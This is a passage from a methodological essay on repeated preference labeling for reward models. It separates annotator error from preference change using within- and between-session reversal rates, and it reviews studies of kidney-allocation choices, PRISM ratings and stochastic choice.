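The formulas assume that annotators choose A or B. Wang and colleagues also required a choice, except when neither response was valid, because they wanted annotators to look closely at small differences. But an annotator with no preference still has to pick one, and her label looks the same as one that reflects a real preference. The follow-up question about strength helps because researchers can estimate reversal rates separately for the "barely better" labels.

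If a study does offer a tie option, its designers need to define a reversal. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) uses a helpful scheme, developed for AI judges, that counts cases where the judge picks opposite winners separately from cases where it picks a winner once and "Equal" once. Suppose that out of 100 replicate pairs, annotators choose the same winner in 70, opposite winners in 8, a winner and a tie in 14, and a tie both times in 8. The reversal rate could be 8% of all pairs, about 10% of the pairs with two winners, or 22% if any difference counts.

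None of these is wrong, but they answer different questions and can't be compared across studies. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* let participants answer "about the same", so some of its 24 failures to favor the same response may have been ties. Discarding ties would remove many of the close comparisons, where reversals are probably most common.

### The gap between sessions and the people who don't return

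Short gaps between sessions leave little time for preferences to change, but more participants drop out when the gaps are long. A developer should choose a gap similar to the delay between collecting the labels and using them. If labels collected in March will train a model in June, how often preferences change over three days is not very informative.

Existing evidence does not show that one interval is best. Abercrombie and colleagues describe a study of word alignment, a task in translation research, in which annotators became steadily less consistent as the gap grew from one week to two weeks to a month. Schwarz and colleagues describe an experiment on health questionnaires in which answers were about as reliable after two weeks as after two days. Using more than one gap, as in the protocol, lets researchers look for a trend in their own data.

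Reversals can increase over time because annotators forget their earlier labels, as well as because their preferences change. Rettig and Struminskaya (2023), in *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*, report that in the Dutch study about 70% of people correctly repeated an answer after nine minutes and about 40% after two weeks. In their own German survey, some people still remembered their answers after four months, though far fewer than in single-session studies. If annotators copied 30% of labels within a session and 15% between sessions, the two biases would roughly cancel in our example, giving an estimated change rate of 9.7%. Researchers can't count on the biases canceling, so they should check how well annotators remember their labels at each gap.

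Dropout can be severe. Of the 1,410 people in the study by Keswani and colleagues, 1,227 passed all the attention checks, 404 of these completed at least three sessions, and only 132 completed all five. Abercrombie and colleagues lost 14 of 30 annotators over two weeks. The people who return may well be more careful than those who leave.

This matters most if researchers estimate the within-session reversal rate from all annotators but the between-session rate from only those who return. Suppose a third of annotators return, and they reverse 10% of labels within a session while the others reverse 20%. The pooled within-session rate would be about 17%. If returners reverse 18% of labels between sessions, using the pooled rate would lower the estimated rate of preference change from 10% to 2%. Both rates should come from the same people. Even then, the result describes only annotators who return,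 so the study should also report how often those who left reversed their labels in the first session. Payment can reduce dropout. The German survey pays 4 euros per wave and a 10-euro bonus for completing all six waves in a year.

### How many replicate pairs are enough?

With *n_w* independent replicate pairs within sessions and *n_b* between sessions, the standard error of the estimated change rate is approximately

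$$SE(\hat c) \approx \frac{1}{1-2d_w}\sqrt{\frac{d_b(1-d_b)}{n_b}+(1-2c)^2\,\frac{d_w(1-d_w)}{n_w}}$$

The two terms under the root are the sampling errors of the two reversal rates. With 1,000 pairs of each kind and reversal rates of 10% and 18%, the standard error is about 0.018. A 95% confidence interval for the change rate would run from roughly 6.5% to 13.5%, which is narrow enough to show that some preferences changed but not to distinguish a change rate of 8% from one of 12%.

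Because the formula for the change rate divides by 1 − 2*d_w*, noisy queries are much less informative. Suppose the true change rate is 10% and we have 1,000 pairs of each kind. If annotators reverse 30% of labels within a session, the standard error is about 0.047. If they reverse 42%, it is about 0.125, which is larger than the change rate. Bringing the standard error back to 0.018 at that reversal rate would take nearly 50,000 pairs of each kind. When annotators answer at random, they reverse half their labels whether or not their preferences have changed, and the formula divides by zero.

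Replicate pairs from the same annotator are not fully independent, because some people reverse more labels than others. A standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*, where *k* is the number of pairs per annotator and *ρ* is the correlation between pairs from the same person. If *ρ* is 0.05, 1,000 pairs of each kind give a standard error of about 0.022 with 100 annotators and about 0.033 with 20. The 40 annotators in the protocol would give about 0.026. Researchers can estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole annotators. This also accounts for the repeated use of a label, which may appear in several between-session pairs.

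With 30 pairs of each kind, the estimated change rate for a single annotator has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. If her estimated rate is 10%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 30%. Differences between annotators' estimates would therefore be mostly due to chance, and so would any ranking based on them.

Pooling data in a hierarchical model can help with this. Each person's estimate draws on the whole group, and the estimates for people with little data move closest to the group average. Schramm simulated 60 people choosing among three options and estimated how often each person held each set of preferences. In all three kinds of simulation he ran, the hierarchical model with 12 blocks per person had smaller average squared errors than separate maximum-likelihood estimates with 24 blocks. So pooling reduced error more than doubling the data did, at least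 for groups whose members resemble one another to some extent. It helped less with only 15 people.

### Which queries to repeat

Researchers will find few reversals if they repeat only obvious queries and many if they repeat only the hardest ones. Abercrombie and colleagues used only contested items, so their annotators' rate of self-agreement is probably not typical. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* screened 100 response pairs per participant and kept the 15 with the most substantial differences based on personal memories, which probably excluded many near-ties.

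Keswani and colleagues varied the difficulty on purpose. In two of their repeated scenarios, seven features favored one patient and one favored the other. Two more had two features on each side and four that were equal, and the last two had four on each side. A labeling study could do something similar with three kinds of queries:

- *Clear* queries, such as a correct calculation against an incorrect one. Reversals here are mostly slips, so a high rate suggests a confusing interface or inattentive annotators.
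- *Contested* queries, such as a warm refusal against a brief one. Several of them should involve the same trade-off, so that researchers can see whether labels reverse together.
- *Value-laden* queries, such as a neutral answer about abortion against one that takes a side. When Ghafouri and colleagues classified inconsistent ratings in PRISM, they attributed all those on generic content to non-attitudes and most of those on value-laden content to judgments formed on the spot.

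Estimating the rates separately for each kind makes the estimates somewhat less precise. With about 400 within-session pairs per kind and as many between sessions, the standard error would be roughly 0.03 even before correcting for repeated use of the same annotators. A pilot with other people can identify queries that get nearly random answers. Repeating many of those queries would do little to help measure change, but the final report should still include how common they are.

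If the aim is to describe the whole dataset, it would be better to draw many random sets of ten queries within each kind of query and give each set to a few annotators. Giving every annotator the same ten would yield decent estimates for those ten but little information about the rest of the dataset.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Much of the published advice on repeated labels is about training the most accurate model, or ranking models most reliably, with a given number of labels. It often favors labeling more items once each. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) concludes that when examples are cheap and labels are expensive, it is better to label many examples once than a few several times, provided the workers are good enough. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rating *n* documents once gave more stable rankings than rating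 half as many twice.

Whether to relabel old examples or label new ones depends on how noisy the labels are. In simulations for *ActiveLab* (2023), a method for choosing which examples to label next, allowing extra labels on old examples produced models at least as accurate as those produced by labeling only new ones. The advantage was larger when annotators made more errors.

We can't use these results to decide how many replicates to collect, because the extra labels generally come from different people. *ActiveLab* simulates several annotators with different error rates. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) compares 12,000 examples labeled once with 4,000 labeled three times, and draws each simulated label at random from the dataset's existing labels for that example. Such labels can show how much annotators vary as a group, but not whether any of them changed their mind.

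*Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) treats returning to the same annotator and going to several as equivalent in probability, on the grounds that one annotator with a given error rate is like a pool of imaginary annotators, one of whom answers each time. This works if her errors are independent. It fails if she remembers her first label, consistently misunderstands the instructions, or sincerely prefers the response that most people reject. In the last case, asking her three times would produce the same label three times, while asking three people would probably produce the opposite majority.

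The case for labeling most queries once still holds, but a study can also repeat a small subset to measure annotator error and changes in preference. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest this in response to the objection that consistency checks cost too much, although they add that nobody knows how small the subset can be. The precision calculation gives a partial answer, the number of pairs needed for a given standard error.

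In the protocol above, each annotator labels each of ten repeated queries six times. Ten of those 60 labels would have been useful anyway, so the repeats add 50 labels per annotator, or 2,000 in total. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that built a large preference dataset, each human label cost between $0.10 and $0.70. At those prices, the extra labels would cost between $200 and $1,400, not counting check items, recruitment and bonuses for returning. They would add 2% to the number of labels in a dataset of 100,000 comparisons.

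A fixed number of extra labels can go to more repeats per person, more people, or a different mix of within-session and between-session pairs. The mix has little effect on precision. With reversal rates of 10% and 18%, the best split of 2,000 independent pairs is about 770 within sessions and 1,230 between them, but this reduces the standard error by less than 3% compared with an even split. Adding annotators improves estimates for the whole group more than adding repeats does. But a developer who wants to know about particular annotators, perhaps to train personalized reward models, needs many repeats from each.

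Some developers already pay for most of what a repeated-labeling study needs. *PARIKSHA* included nearly 2,000 duplicate comparisons, each judged by three people. If a similar project sent both copies of each comparison to the same three annotators, it would have almost 6,000 replicate pairs. It could show both copies in one session for half of the pairs and in separate sessions for the other half, without buying more labels.

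## What have repeated queries to the same person shown?

People often reverse their choices when a question is contested and rarely when it is clear. Researchers don't know how many of these reversals are errors and how many are changes of preference. None of the studies below reports separate reversal rates within and between sessions, although two collected the data to calculate both.

Those two studies are about kidney transplants. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Keswani and colleagues later ran a similar study with many more people. The evidence on AI responses is much more limited. The table lists studies in which researchers deliberately asked the same people to judge the same items again.

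| Study | Judgment | People analyzed | Timing | Copies per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boerstler and colleagues, Study One | Which patient gets a kidney | 19 | Up to ten sessions in two weeks | One |
| Boerstler and colleagues, Study Two | Which patient gets a kidney | 52 | Up to ten sessions in two weeks | Two |
| Keswani and colleagues | Which patient gets a kidney | 404 | Three to five sessions, about two days apart | Two |
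| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Which AI response is better | 10 | Two sessions, three days apart | One |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | How to label a text | 16 | Two rounds, two weeks apart | One |

### Few researchers publish repeat labels

Abercrombie and colleagues found 56 papers with repeat labels, less than 0.07% of the archive they searched. More than half are about machine translation, where researchers mostly ask people to judge translation quality. Fifteen don't give enough information to work out the time between the two labels. In most of the others, annotators repeated their labels in the same session, so these papers provide little evidence about changes over days. None of the 56 suggests that inconsistency could reveal anything beyond the quality of the labels or the annotator.

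The archive covers research on language processing, and many RLHF papers appear elsewhere, so the count shows how unusual the practice is in that field but not how many reward model developers have tried it.

Besides the word-alignment study, one paper among the 56 tested the effect of time. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) had people repeat ratings of emotional tone after gaps of a few minutes to a few days, and found more inconsistency after longer gaps. Changed judgments or forgetting could explain this.

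In their own retest, Abercrombie and colleagues found that self-agreement depended somewhat on the task. It ranged from 69.2% for judging whether a text was positive, negative or objective to 80.5% for judging whether a word referred to something. The annotators differed little from one another. The least consistent repeated 67.5% of her labels and the most consistent 81.5%. The standard deviation across annotators was 4.3 percentage points, and with 200 items per person, chance alone would produce about 3. Dropping a few erratic annotators would therefore have done little to improve these labels.

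### Easy choices and hard choices

In Study Two, Boerstler and colleagues described each patient by five features: years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, expected working hours and weight. Each session contained 60 choices. Six scenarios appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and the side each patient appeared on randomized. The researchers designed three of the six to be uncontroversial and three to divide people. They excluded sessions with a failed attention check and participants who gave fewer than half of the 600 answers requested.

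*Response stability* measures consistency as the share of a person's answers that match the patient she chose more often. Average stability was between 99.0% and 99.6% on the uncontroversial scenarios and between 85.8% and 87.9% on the controversial ones, where individuals ranged from 50% to 100%. Only 5 of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time to all six controversial scenarios.

Study One was smaller and described patients by four features. Stability was again about 99% on the uncontroversial scenarios. It was between 89.7% and 95.3% on the three scenarios that the researchers expected to be controversial. Only one of these really divided participants, and it had the lowest stability. Keswani and colleagues also found that people answered less consistently on scenarios where they agreed less with each other.

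Still, people agreed with themselves far more than with others. In one controversial scenario in Study Two, 53% of all answers favored one patient and 47% the other. Two answers from different people would match about half the time, but two answers from the same person matched about 80% of the time, by a calculation explained below. Most of the disagreement in that scenario therefore came from differences between people that lasted through the study, rather than from noise or from everyone being nearly indifferent.

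Wrong clicks explain few of the reversals. A participant should be about as likely to click on the wrong patient in an easy choice as in a hard one, and at most 1% of answers to easy choices differed from the participant's usual answer. Study Two also asked people to confirm each choice in a pop-up window, and they went back less than 2% of the time, even on controversial scenarios. This is weaker evidence than the easy choices, because people who have confirmed hundreds of choices may stop reading the window.

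Misreading is harder to rule out. In one uncontroversial scenario, patient A would gain 20 years of life and patient B only 5. Patient A also had two elderly dependents while patient B had none, had waited longer and had a normal weight. Patient B's only advantage was being able to work more hours. Someone who misread one of these facts would probably still choose patient A. The controversial scenarios were more evenly balanced, so the same mistake could change the choice. Both research groups also found more instability when participants chose between options they valued about equally, which fits several explanations besides error.

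Other kinds of moral judgments seem about as unstable. Boerstler and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked participants whether someone should sacrifice some people to save others. Between 8% and 20% of participants switched their answer when asked again.

### Why 86% stability is not a 14% reversal rate

If a person makes her usual choice 86% of the time, independently on each occasion, her reversal rate is about 24%, not 14%. Stability is the share of answers that match the person's usual answer, while the reversal rate is the share of pairs of answers that differ. Two answers differ when exactly one of them is the unusual choice, which has a probability of 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or about 0.24.

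We can also count the pairs directly, without assuming independence. If a person makes her usual choice *k* times out of *n*, then

$$\text{share of pairs that are reversals} = \frac{2k(n-k)}{n(n-1)}$$

For example, someone who makes her usual choice in 17 of 20 presentations has a stability of 85%, and 51 of her 190 pairs of answers (27%) are reversals.

Applying the formula to participants' average stability would overstate the reversal rate, because some participants are more stable than others. Suppose one participant always gives the same answer and another gives her usual answer 72% of the time. Their average stability is 86%, but the first never reverses and the second reverses about 40% of pairs, for an average of about 20%. In Study Two, stability on the controversial scenarios had a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. With this variation taken into account, participants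 reversed roughly 20% of pairs on those scenarios.

Measured stability also depends on how often a study repeats each question, and the same behavior will look more stable with fewer repeats. A person who flips a coin every time will, by chance, choose one patient more often than the other. On average, she will look 59% stable after 20 presentations and 66% stable after six.

Keswani and colleagues use the same kind of measure. They report that response instability, the share of answers that depart from a person's usual one, averaged between 6% and 20% and was higher for scenarios with more trade-offs. Participants saw each scenario six to ten times, so an average instability of 20% means that people reversed between 22% and 37% of pairs, depending on how much they varied. For 6%, the range is about 7% to 12%.

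These reversal rates come from hypothetical decisions about patients described by a short list of facts. People comparing two long AI responses have more to read and more ways to weigh it, so their rates could easily differ.

### Both kinds of repeat in one figure

Study Two and the study by Keswani and colleagues both showed scenarios twice per session, as a true-and-error analysis requires. But both papers, even in their appendices, combine all the presentations into one stability figure.

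That figure comes mostly from comparing responses from different sessions. A person who completed all ten sessions of Study Two saw each repeated scenario 20 times. Only 10 of the resulting 190 pairs of responses fall within a session. In the later study, the share of pairs within a session is 20% for someone who completed three sessions and 11% for someone who completed five.

The reversal rate of roughly 20% on the controversial scenarios is close to a between-session rate, and very different combinations of error and change could have produced it. It could reflect an error rate of about 11% with no change in preferences, or a change rate of about 21% with no errors. If participants reversed 10% of pairs within sessions, the error rate would be about 5% and the change rate about 13%.

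The existing data might be enough to settle this for kidney allocation. Participants in Study Two gave 5,544 answers to repeated scenarios, which would make up to 2,772 within-session pairs. The 404 people in the later study completed 1,662 sessions, each with six replicate pairs, which should give nearly 10,000 within-session pairs. With that many pairs, the standard error of the estimated change rate would be about one percentage point, even after a moderate correction for having many pairs from the same person. At reversal rates like those in the earlier examples, this is precise enough to distinguish a change rate of 5% from one of 10%.

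### Do people change how they decide?

Both research groups also looked for changes in preferences using all the answers, not only the repeated ones. They fitted a statistical model to each participant's answers in each session, then checked how often the same participant's models from different sessions predicted the same choice. If a person started to care more about dependents and less about waiting time, her later model should make different predictions.

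In Study Two, models fitted to the same person's answers in different sessions agreed on 79.6% of possible choices, compared with 73.4% for models of different people. Models fitted to 60 answers are imprecise, so even a perfectly consistent person would not reach 100%. Boerstler and colleagues therefore simulated participants who always applied the same rules in the same order, starting with who had waited longer. Their models agreed 88.6% of the time. The researchers took the gap between 79.6% and 88.6% as evidence that real people change how they decide.

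This conclusion is too strong, because the simulated participants never made errors. Suppose a real person has fixed preferences but gives a few wrong answers in every session. The wrong answers will fall on different scenarios each time, so her models will also disagree more than those of a perfectly consistent person. A fair comparison would add errors to the simulated answers at a realistic rate, which could come from the within-session pairs.

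Keswani and colleagues have better evidence because they looked at timing. After correcting for agreement expected by chance, they found that a person's models agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (a rank correlation of −0.12). Fixed preferences with a constant error rate would not produce this trend, so some people's preferences may have changed. But the trend is weak, and it comes from comparing different people as well as different gaps. If people who took longer breaks were also less careful, the trend could appear without any change in preferences.

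They also divided participants into four groups, splitting them near the middle on both response stability and the stability of their models:

| Answers to repeated scenarios | Models from different sessions | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | The same, but started with more complex models |
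| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features and changed their weights most |

The two measures were strongly related (a rank correlation of 0.65), so most people were either stable on both or unstable on both. We would expect this if people mainly differed in how many errors they made, since errors affect both the repeated answers and the fitted models, but also if they differed in how often their preferences changed.

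The trend toward simpler decisions looks more like a real change. People with stable answers gave increasing weight to the feature they cared about most. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people may have been working out what mattered to them, or may have grown tired and taken a shortcut. It is also possible that participants' preferences stayed the same and they made fewer errors with practice. Random errors make a fitted model give some weight to features that a person ignores, so fewer errors would make the model look simpler.

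The changing weights in the least stable group are weaker evidence of changing preferences than they appear to be. The researchers added up how much the weights moved between consecutive sessions, and this running total was strongly correlated with the session number (*r* = 0.74). But a running total of movements can never go down, so it would rise even if every movement came from random labeling errors. The larger total in this group shows that their models varied more, but not how much of the variation came from changing preferences rather than labeling errors.

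### Unstable people are harder to predict

Keswani and colleagues also tested whether instability matters for models that learn from people's choices. For each participant, they trained two kinds of neural network on 80% of that person's answers and tested them on the rest. One was a Bradley-Terry model that scored patients instead of responses. They also trained a single GPT-2 language model on half of everyone's answers combined.

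The Bradley-Terry model's error rate for people who were unstable on both measures was 16 percentage points higher than for people who were stable on both, and 11 points higher than for people who were unstable on only one. The other neural network gave similar results. For the shared GPT-2 model, the gap between the most and least stable groups was only 5 points, but it made more errors in every group than the individual models did.

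We can't tell from these differences whether the unstable people were making errors or changing their minds. If someone has fixed preferences but mislabels 10% of choices, even a perfect model of those preferences would fail to predict 10% of the labels. A model would also do badly on someone whose preferences had changed several times, because no single set of scores would fit all of that person's answers.

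A rise in prediction errors over time would be better evidence of changing preferences. If a person makes errors at a constant rate and her preferences never change, a model trained on her first session should predict her choices in the second and fifth sessions equally well. If her preferences drift, its predictions should get steadily worse.

To test this, the researchers trained a Bradley-Terry model on one session and tracked its errors over later ones. For people who were unstable on both measures, errors rose significantly when the model was trained on the first, third or fourth session, and the rise narrowly missed significance when it was trained on the second. The effect was modest. With training on the first session, this group's error rate, as estimated by regression, rose by about 4 percentage points between the 10th and 240th later choices, compared with about 2 points for the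 most stable group.

This is some of the better evidence that preferences drifted. Another explanation is that people became more careless as the study went on, which would make their later answers harder to predict even if their preferences stayed the same. Carelessness would also increase reversals within a session, so comparing those reversals in early and late sessions would test this explanation.

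### The same AI responses three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used comparisons much more like those that developers use to train reward models. Participants compared two responses to a query from their own ChatGPT history, one of which drew on personal information about them. In the three-day retest described earlier, they reversed at most 24 of 75 choices, or 32%.

Even if none of the 24 involved a tie, the figure is uncertain because of chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 43%, and would be wider if it accounted for all the comparisons coming from only ten people.

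A larger sample would narrow that interval but could not separate error from change without repeats within a session. If annotators had an error rate of 10%, for example, a 32% reversal rate would imply a change rate of about 22%.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* uses the retest as a benchmark for its reward model. When participants first labeled a response "much better", they favored it again 73.9% of the time. The reward model predicted 72.8% of such labels for people it had not seen in training, and the paper describes this as approaching the participants' own consistency.

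The 73.9% figure is not a ceiling on what a reward model could achieve, so that comparison makes the model look closer to the limit than it may be. When two labels from the same person disagree, either one may be the error, so self-agreement is lower than the accuracy of each label. If all the failures to repeat a "much better" judgment were reversals caused by independent errors, the error rate would be about 15%, and a model that knew every participant's true preferences would predict about 85% of the labels. If the participants had instead changed their minds without making errors, there would be no such limit on predicting the labels from the first session.

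### Repeated ratings in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues searched existing data instead of running a retest of this kind. They looked for annotators who happened to have rated similar or identical material more than once. One of their two datasets was PRISM, in which people score individual chatbot replies.

One paper looked for pairs of very similar prompts rated by the same annotator and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. Its main analysis reports 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 (20%). A robustness check with the same similarity threshold reports 24,138 out of 43,933 (55%), and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

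Neither figure is a retest rate, because similar prompts can have different replies. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies, and in 44 of those the replies also came from the same model. In the other 71 pairs, the replies differed, so the annotator may have thought that one was better.

The 44 identical cases are therefore the most useful. The two scores differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90. The researchers read each case and sorted it into one of four categories:

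| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no real preference | 25 | An accurate answer about geocaching, scored 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference: a judgment formed on the spot | 14 | Cookbook advice in reply to a request for a story, scored 100 and 50 |
| Measurement artifact: confusion or inattention | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

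Only the four measurement artifacts are clearly classified as errors, but the other cases may contain errors too. Someone who gives 15 points to a good answer about geocaching may have no preference, may have misread the answer, or may have moved the slider the wrong way. Classifying cases by their content can't show which explanation is correct.

The researchers classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, and they see this as a sign that the categories are meaningful. But the pattern does little to confirm the categories, because the researchers classified a case as a non-attitude largely on the grounds that its content gave people no plausible reason for a preference, which is true of greetings almost by definition.

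Even with perfect classification, the 44 cases could not show how often people reverse their judgments, because the researchers selected them for having scores that differed by at least 15 points. To calculate a rate, we would also need to know how many identical replies received similar scores. Similarly, the 57% share of non-attitudes among these cases is not the share in PRISM as a whole.

An annotator's scores can also be inconsistent while her preference stays the same, and vice versa. Suppose she gives response A 80 points and response B 60 on Monday, then 55 and 35 on Thursday. Both scores would count as inconsistent because they dropped by 25 points, but she prefers A on both days. If her scores were 70 and 68 on Monday and 69 and 71 on Thursday, neither would count as inconsistent, but her preference would have reversed.

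### Different wordings of the same request

The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. Its 100 annotators never rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of seven pairs of similar prompts. They judged three pairs to be the same request in different words. On those pairs, 16.7% of annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points. In each of the other four pairs, they judged one prompt to be clearly more harmful, but 7.9% of the time annotators rated it at least about 15 points less harmful than the other.

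The results depend heavily on whether the three pairs are equivalent. One pair consists of two requests for dangerous instructions for manipulating a nuclear reactor, and annotators rated one version 15 points more harmful than the other on average. Independent errors would tend to cancel out across annotators, so this shift suggests that many annotators saw a difference between the two versions. One version mentions overriding control systems and ignoring alarms, which may have sounded more reckless. For a pair of questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, the average ratings were identical and only 5% of annotators gave the two versions very different scores.

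In a small follow-up survey, 15 people rated two pairs of reworded prompts. The average shift was 17.7 points, but the effect was significant for only one pair. Sensitivity to wording is a concern for reward models because users can phrase the same request in many ways. But a person whose answer depends on the wording may answer each version the same way every time, so these comparisons can't replace repeating the identical question.

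### What happens when inconsistent annotators are left out

Ghafouri and colleagues report that excluding inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. If the inconsistency consisted of errors, this would be a strong reason to exclude these annotators. But the analysis measures inconsistency without using repeated prompts.

The researchers first had three AI models sort the prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy. For each annotator with at least five ratings on a theme, they divided the variance of those ratings by the variance expected from the same number of her ratings picked at random. A low ratio means that her ratings on that theme were more alike than her ratings overall.

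An annotator can have a high ratio and still be perfectly consistent. Suppose a theme contains both a student's question about a poison and a request for help poisoning someone. An annotator who gives the question 5 points and the request 100, and would give the same scores next week, has a large variance within the theme. An annotator who gives both 95 has a small variance but may be overlooking an important difference.

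Annotators with below-average ratios rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the others did. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased toward leniency. Another explanation is that strict annotators give high ratings to everything on a dangerous theme, while lenient ones distinguish between mild and serious requests. That would produce the same correlation even if everyone's ratings were stable.

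The 13 points are the difference between the more consistent half of the annotators and the less consistent half, although the paper's abstract describes them as the effect of filtering. If both halves gave about the same number of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

The researchers repeatedly drew panels of five from all the annotators, from the more consistent half, and from the less consistent half, and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Panels from the more consistent half reached the opposite verdict to panels drawn from everyone on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. Some of these prompts were probably close to the threshold, where a small change in who votes can change the verdict.

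The filtering result shows that the choice of annotators can affect which prompts a developer treats as harmful. It doesn't show that the excluded ratings were errors, or that the remaining ones better reflect what people value. The researchers leave open whether this filtering would improve a reward model.

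## Is a reversal within one session always an error?

The true-and-error model assumes that true preferences are fixed within a session, so it counts every reversal within a session as an error, including any caused by preferences that change from minute to minute. Repeated labels therefore separate fast variation from slow variation, and we need a further argument to call the fast variation error.

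Suppose an annotator's true preference differs between the two copies of a query in one session with probability *f*. Write *r* = 2*e*(1 − *e*) for the reversal rate that errors alone would produce. If errors and fluctuations are independent,

$$d_w = r + f(1-2r)$$

The within-session reversal rate again gives one equation with two unknowns, the error rate and the fluctuation rate. A reversal rate of 10% fits an error rate of 5.3% with no fluctuation, a fluctuation rate of 10% with no errors, or an error rate of 2.6% with a fluctuation rate of 5.6%.

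The estimated change rate also means something different. In the earlier example, annotators reversed 10% of their choices within a session and 18% between sessions, which gave an estimated change rate of 10%. If they made no errors, their preferences differed between sessions on 18% of queries, and the estimated change rate would cover only changes that take longer than a session.

Reversals on clear queries are mostly slips, which suggests that some of the fast variation is error. Suppose annotators reverse 2% of labels on clear queries and 20% on contested ones. If wrong clicks are equally likely on both, something else must have changed the choice in about 19% of contested pairs. The cause may be misreading, or one of several things we would hesitate to call a mistake.

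### What the rival explanations predict

Reversals between nearly equal options are the hardest to distinguish from error. Psychologists often describe close choices with a drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options until it favors one strongly enough. When the options are close in value, the evidence builds up slowly, so the person takes longer to choose and picks the less valuable option more often. In this model, their preference is stable and picking the less valuable option is an error, though that option is only slightly worse for them.

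The other explanations are that her preference fluctuates, that she constructs a judgment on the spot, that she has no preference, or that she varies her answers on purpose. In their simplest forms, they make the following predictions:

| Explanation | Where reversals occur | Response time | Longer gap within a session | Related queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong click | Equally often at any score margin | Normal | No effect | Reverse separately |
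| Near-tie | Mostly at small margins | Slow | No effect | Reverse separately |
| Fluctuating preference | Mostly at small margins | No clear prediction | More reversals | Reverse together |
| Judgment constructed on the spot | Mostly where the responses have different merits | Slow | More reversals if the context changes | Reverse together if they raise the same consideration |
| No preference | About half of pairs at any margin | Fast | No effect | Reverse separately |
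| Deliberate variation | Mostly where neither response is clearly better | Fast on a recognized repeat | Reversals even when copies are back to back | Reverse separately |

Researchers can use the last two columns to tell wrong clicks from fluctuating or constructed preferences. Wrong clicks, near-ties and absent preferences all produce independent reversals at a constant rate, so these columns can't separate them, and researchers need the score margin and the response time.

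Even the useful predictions have complications. Forgetting also makes reversals more common over longer gaps, and a passing mood can tip several near-ties in the same direction, so they reverse together.

It is especially hard to establish that people construct their preferences to suit the task. People often seem more cautious when they choose between two gambles than when they put a price on each, and some researchers have concluded from this that people have no stable preferences. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that stable preferences can produce the same discrepancy if choices and prices are noisy in different ways. Under the paper's strongest general assumptions about noise, only about 20% of 323 earlier experiments were statistically incompatible with stable preferences.

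Tests on richer data, with choices and prices from the same people, instead rejected stable preferences in roughly 80% of 84 datasets. These tests assumed that preferences and noise follow normal distributions. As O'Donoghue and colleagues point out, a rejection may mean that preferences are unstable or that an assumption about noise is wrong.

A labeling study could test for constructed preferences more directly by varying what comes just before a repeated query. If annotators choose the warm refusal more often after reading condolence notes than after reading legal summaries, independent errors can't explain the difference.

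### Choosing differently on purpose

People sometimes deliberately give different answers to the same question. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) had 80 students choose between gambles. The students first answered ten questions three times each, with the repeats spaced apart and unannounced. Later they answered seven of those questions three times in a row, after being told about the repeats. The experiment paid out on one randomly chosen decision, so nobody could collect winnings from both gambles.

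When repeats were spaced, 90% of students varied their answer to at least one question, and 71% did so even when repeats were consecutive and announced. Almost all the variation came from four hard questions, on which neither gamble was clearly better. On average, 46% of students varied their spaced answers to a hard question, and 41% varied their consecutive answers. When three A-or-B answers are not all the same, exactly two of the three pairs differ, so these figures correspond to reversal rates of roughly 30% and 27% between two answers.

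The true-and-error model would turn a 27% reversal rate into an error rate of about 16%. But of the 52 students who had varied their consecutive answers and whose explanations two coders classified the same way, none reported a mistake. Forty-one said they varied their answers on purpose, mostly to spread their risk, and six said they had changed their minds. Response times also suggest that the students were not judging the gambles afresh. On hard questions, the median was 7 seconds for the first of the consecutive copies and 2 seconds for the others, about as long as it takes to move the mouse.

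These explanations may be unreliable because students gave them after the experiment, when claiming a strategy may have sounded better than admitting indecision. Telling students that a question will appear three times in a row may also lead them to think the experimenter expects varied answers.

Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, repeated the experiment with 109 students and different gambles. Students varied their answers to 38% of hard questions when the repeats were spaced and 27% when they were consecutive. For easy questions, the figures were 34% and 20%. Manghi and colleagues attribute the difference to noise that consecutive repeats remove, and most of the remaining variation to deliberate choice.

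But the comparison exaggerates the decrease, because students saw each question four times in the spaced phase and only three times in the consecutive phase. Someone who independently chooses A 90% of the time has a 34% chance of varying her answer over four presentations and a 27% chance over three. Much of the decrease could therefore come from having fewer chances to vary. The variation that remains in the consecutive phase isn't necessarily deliberate, since people can also make slips on consecutive questions.

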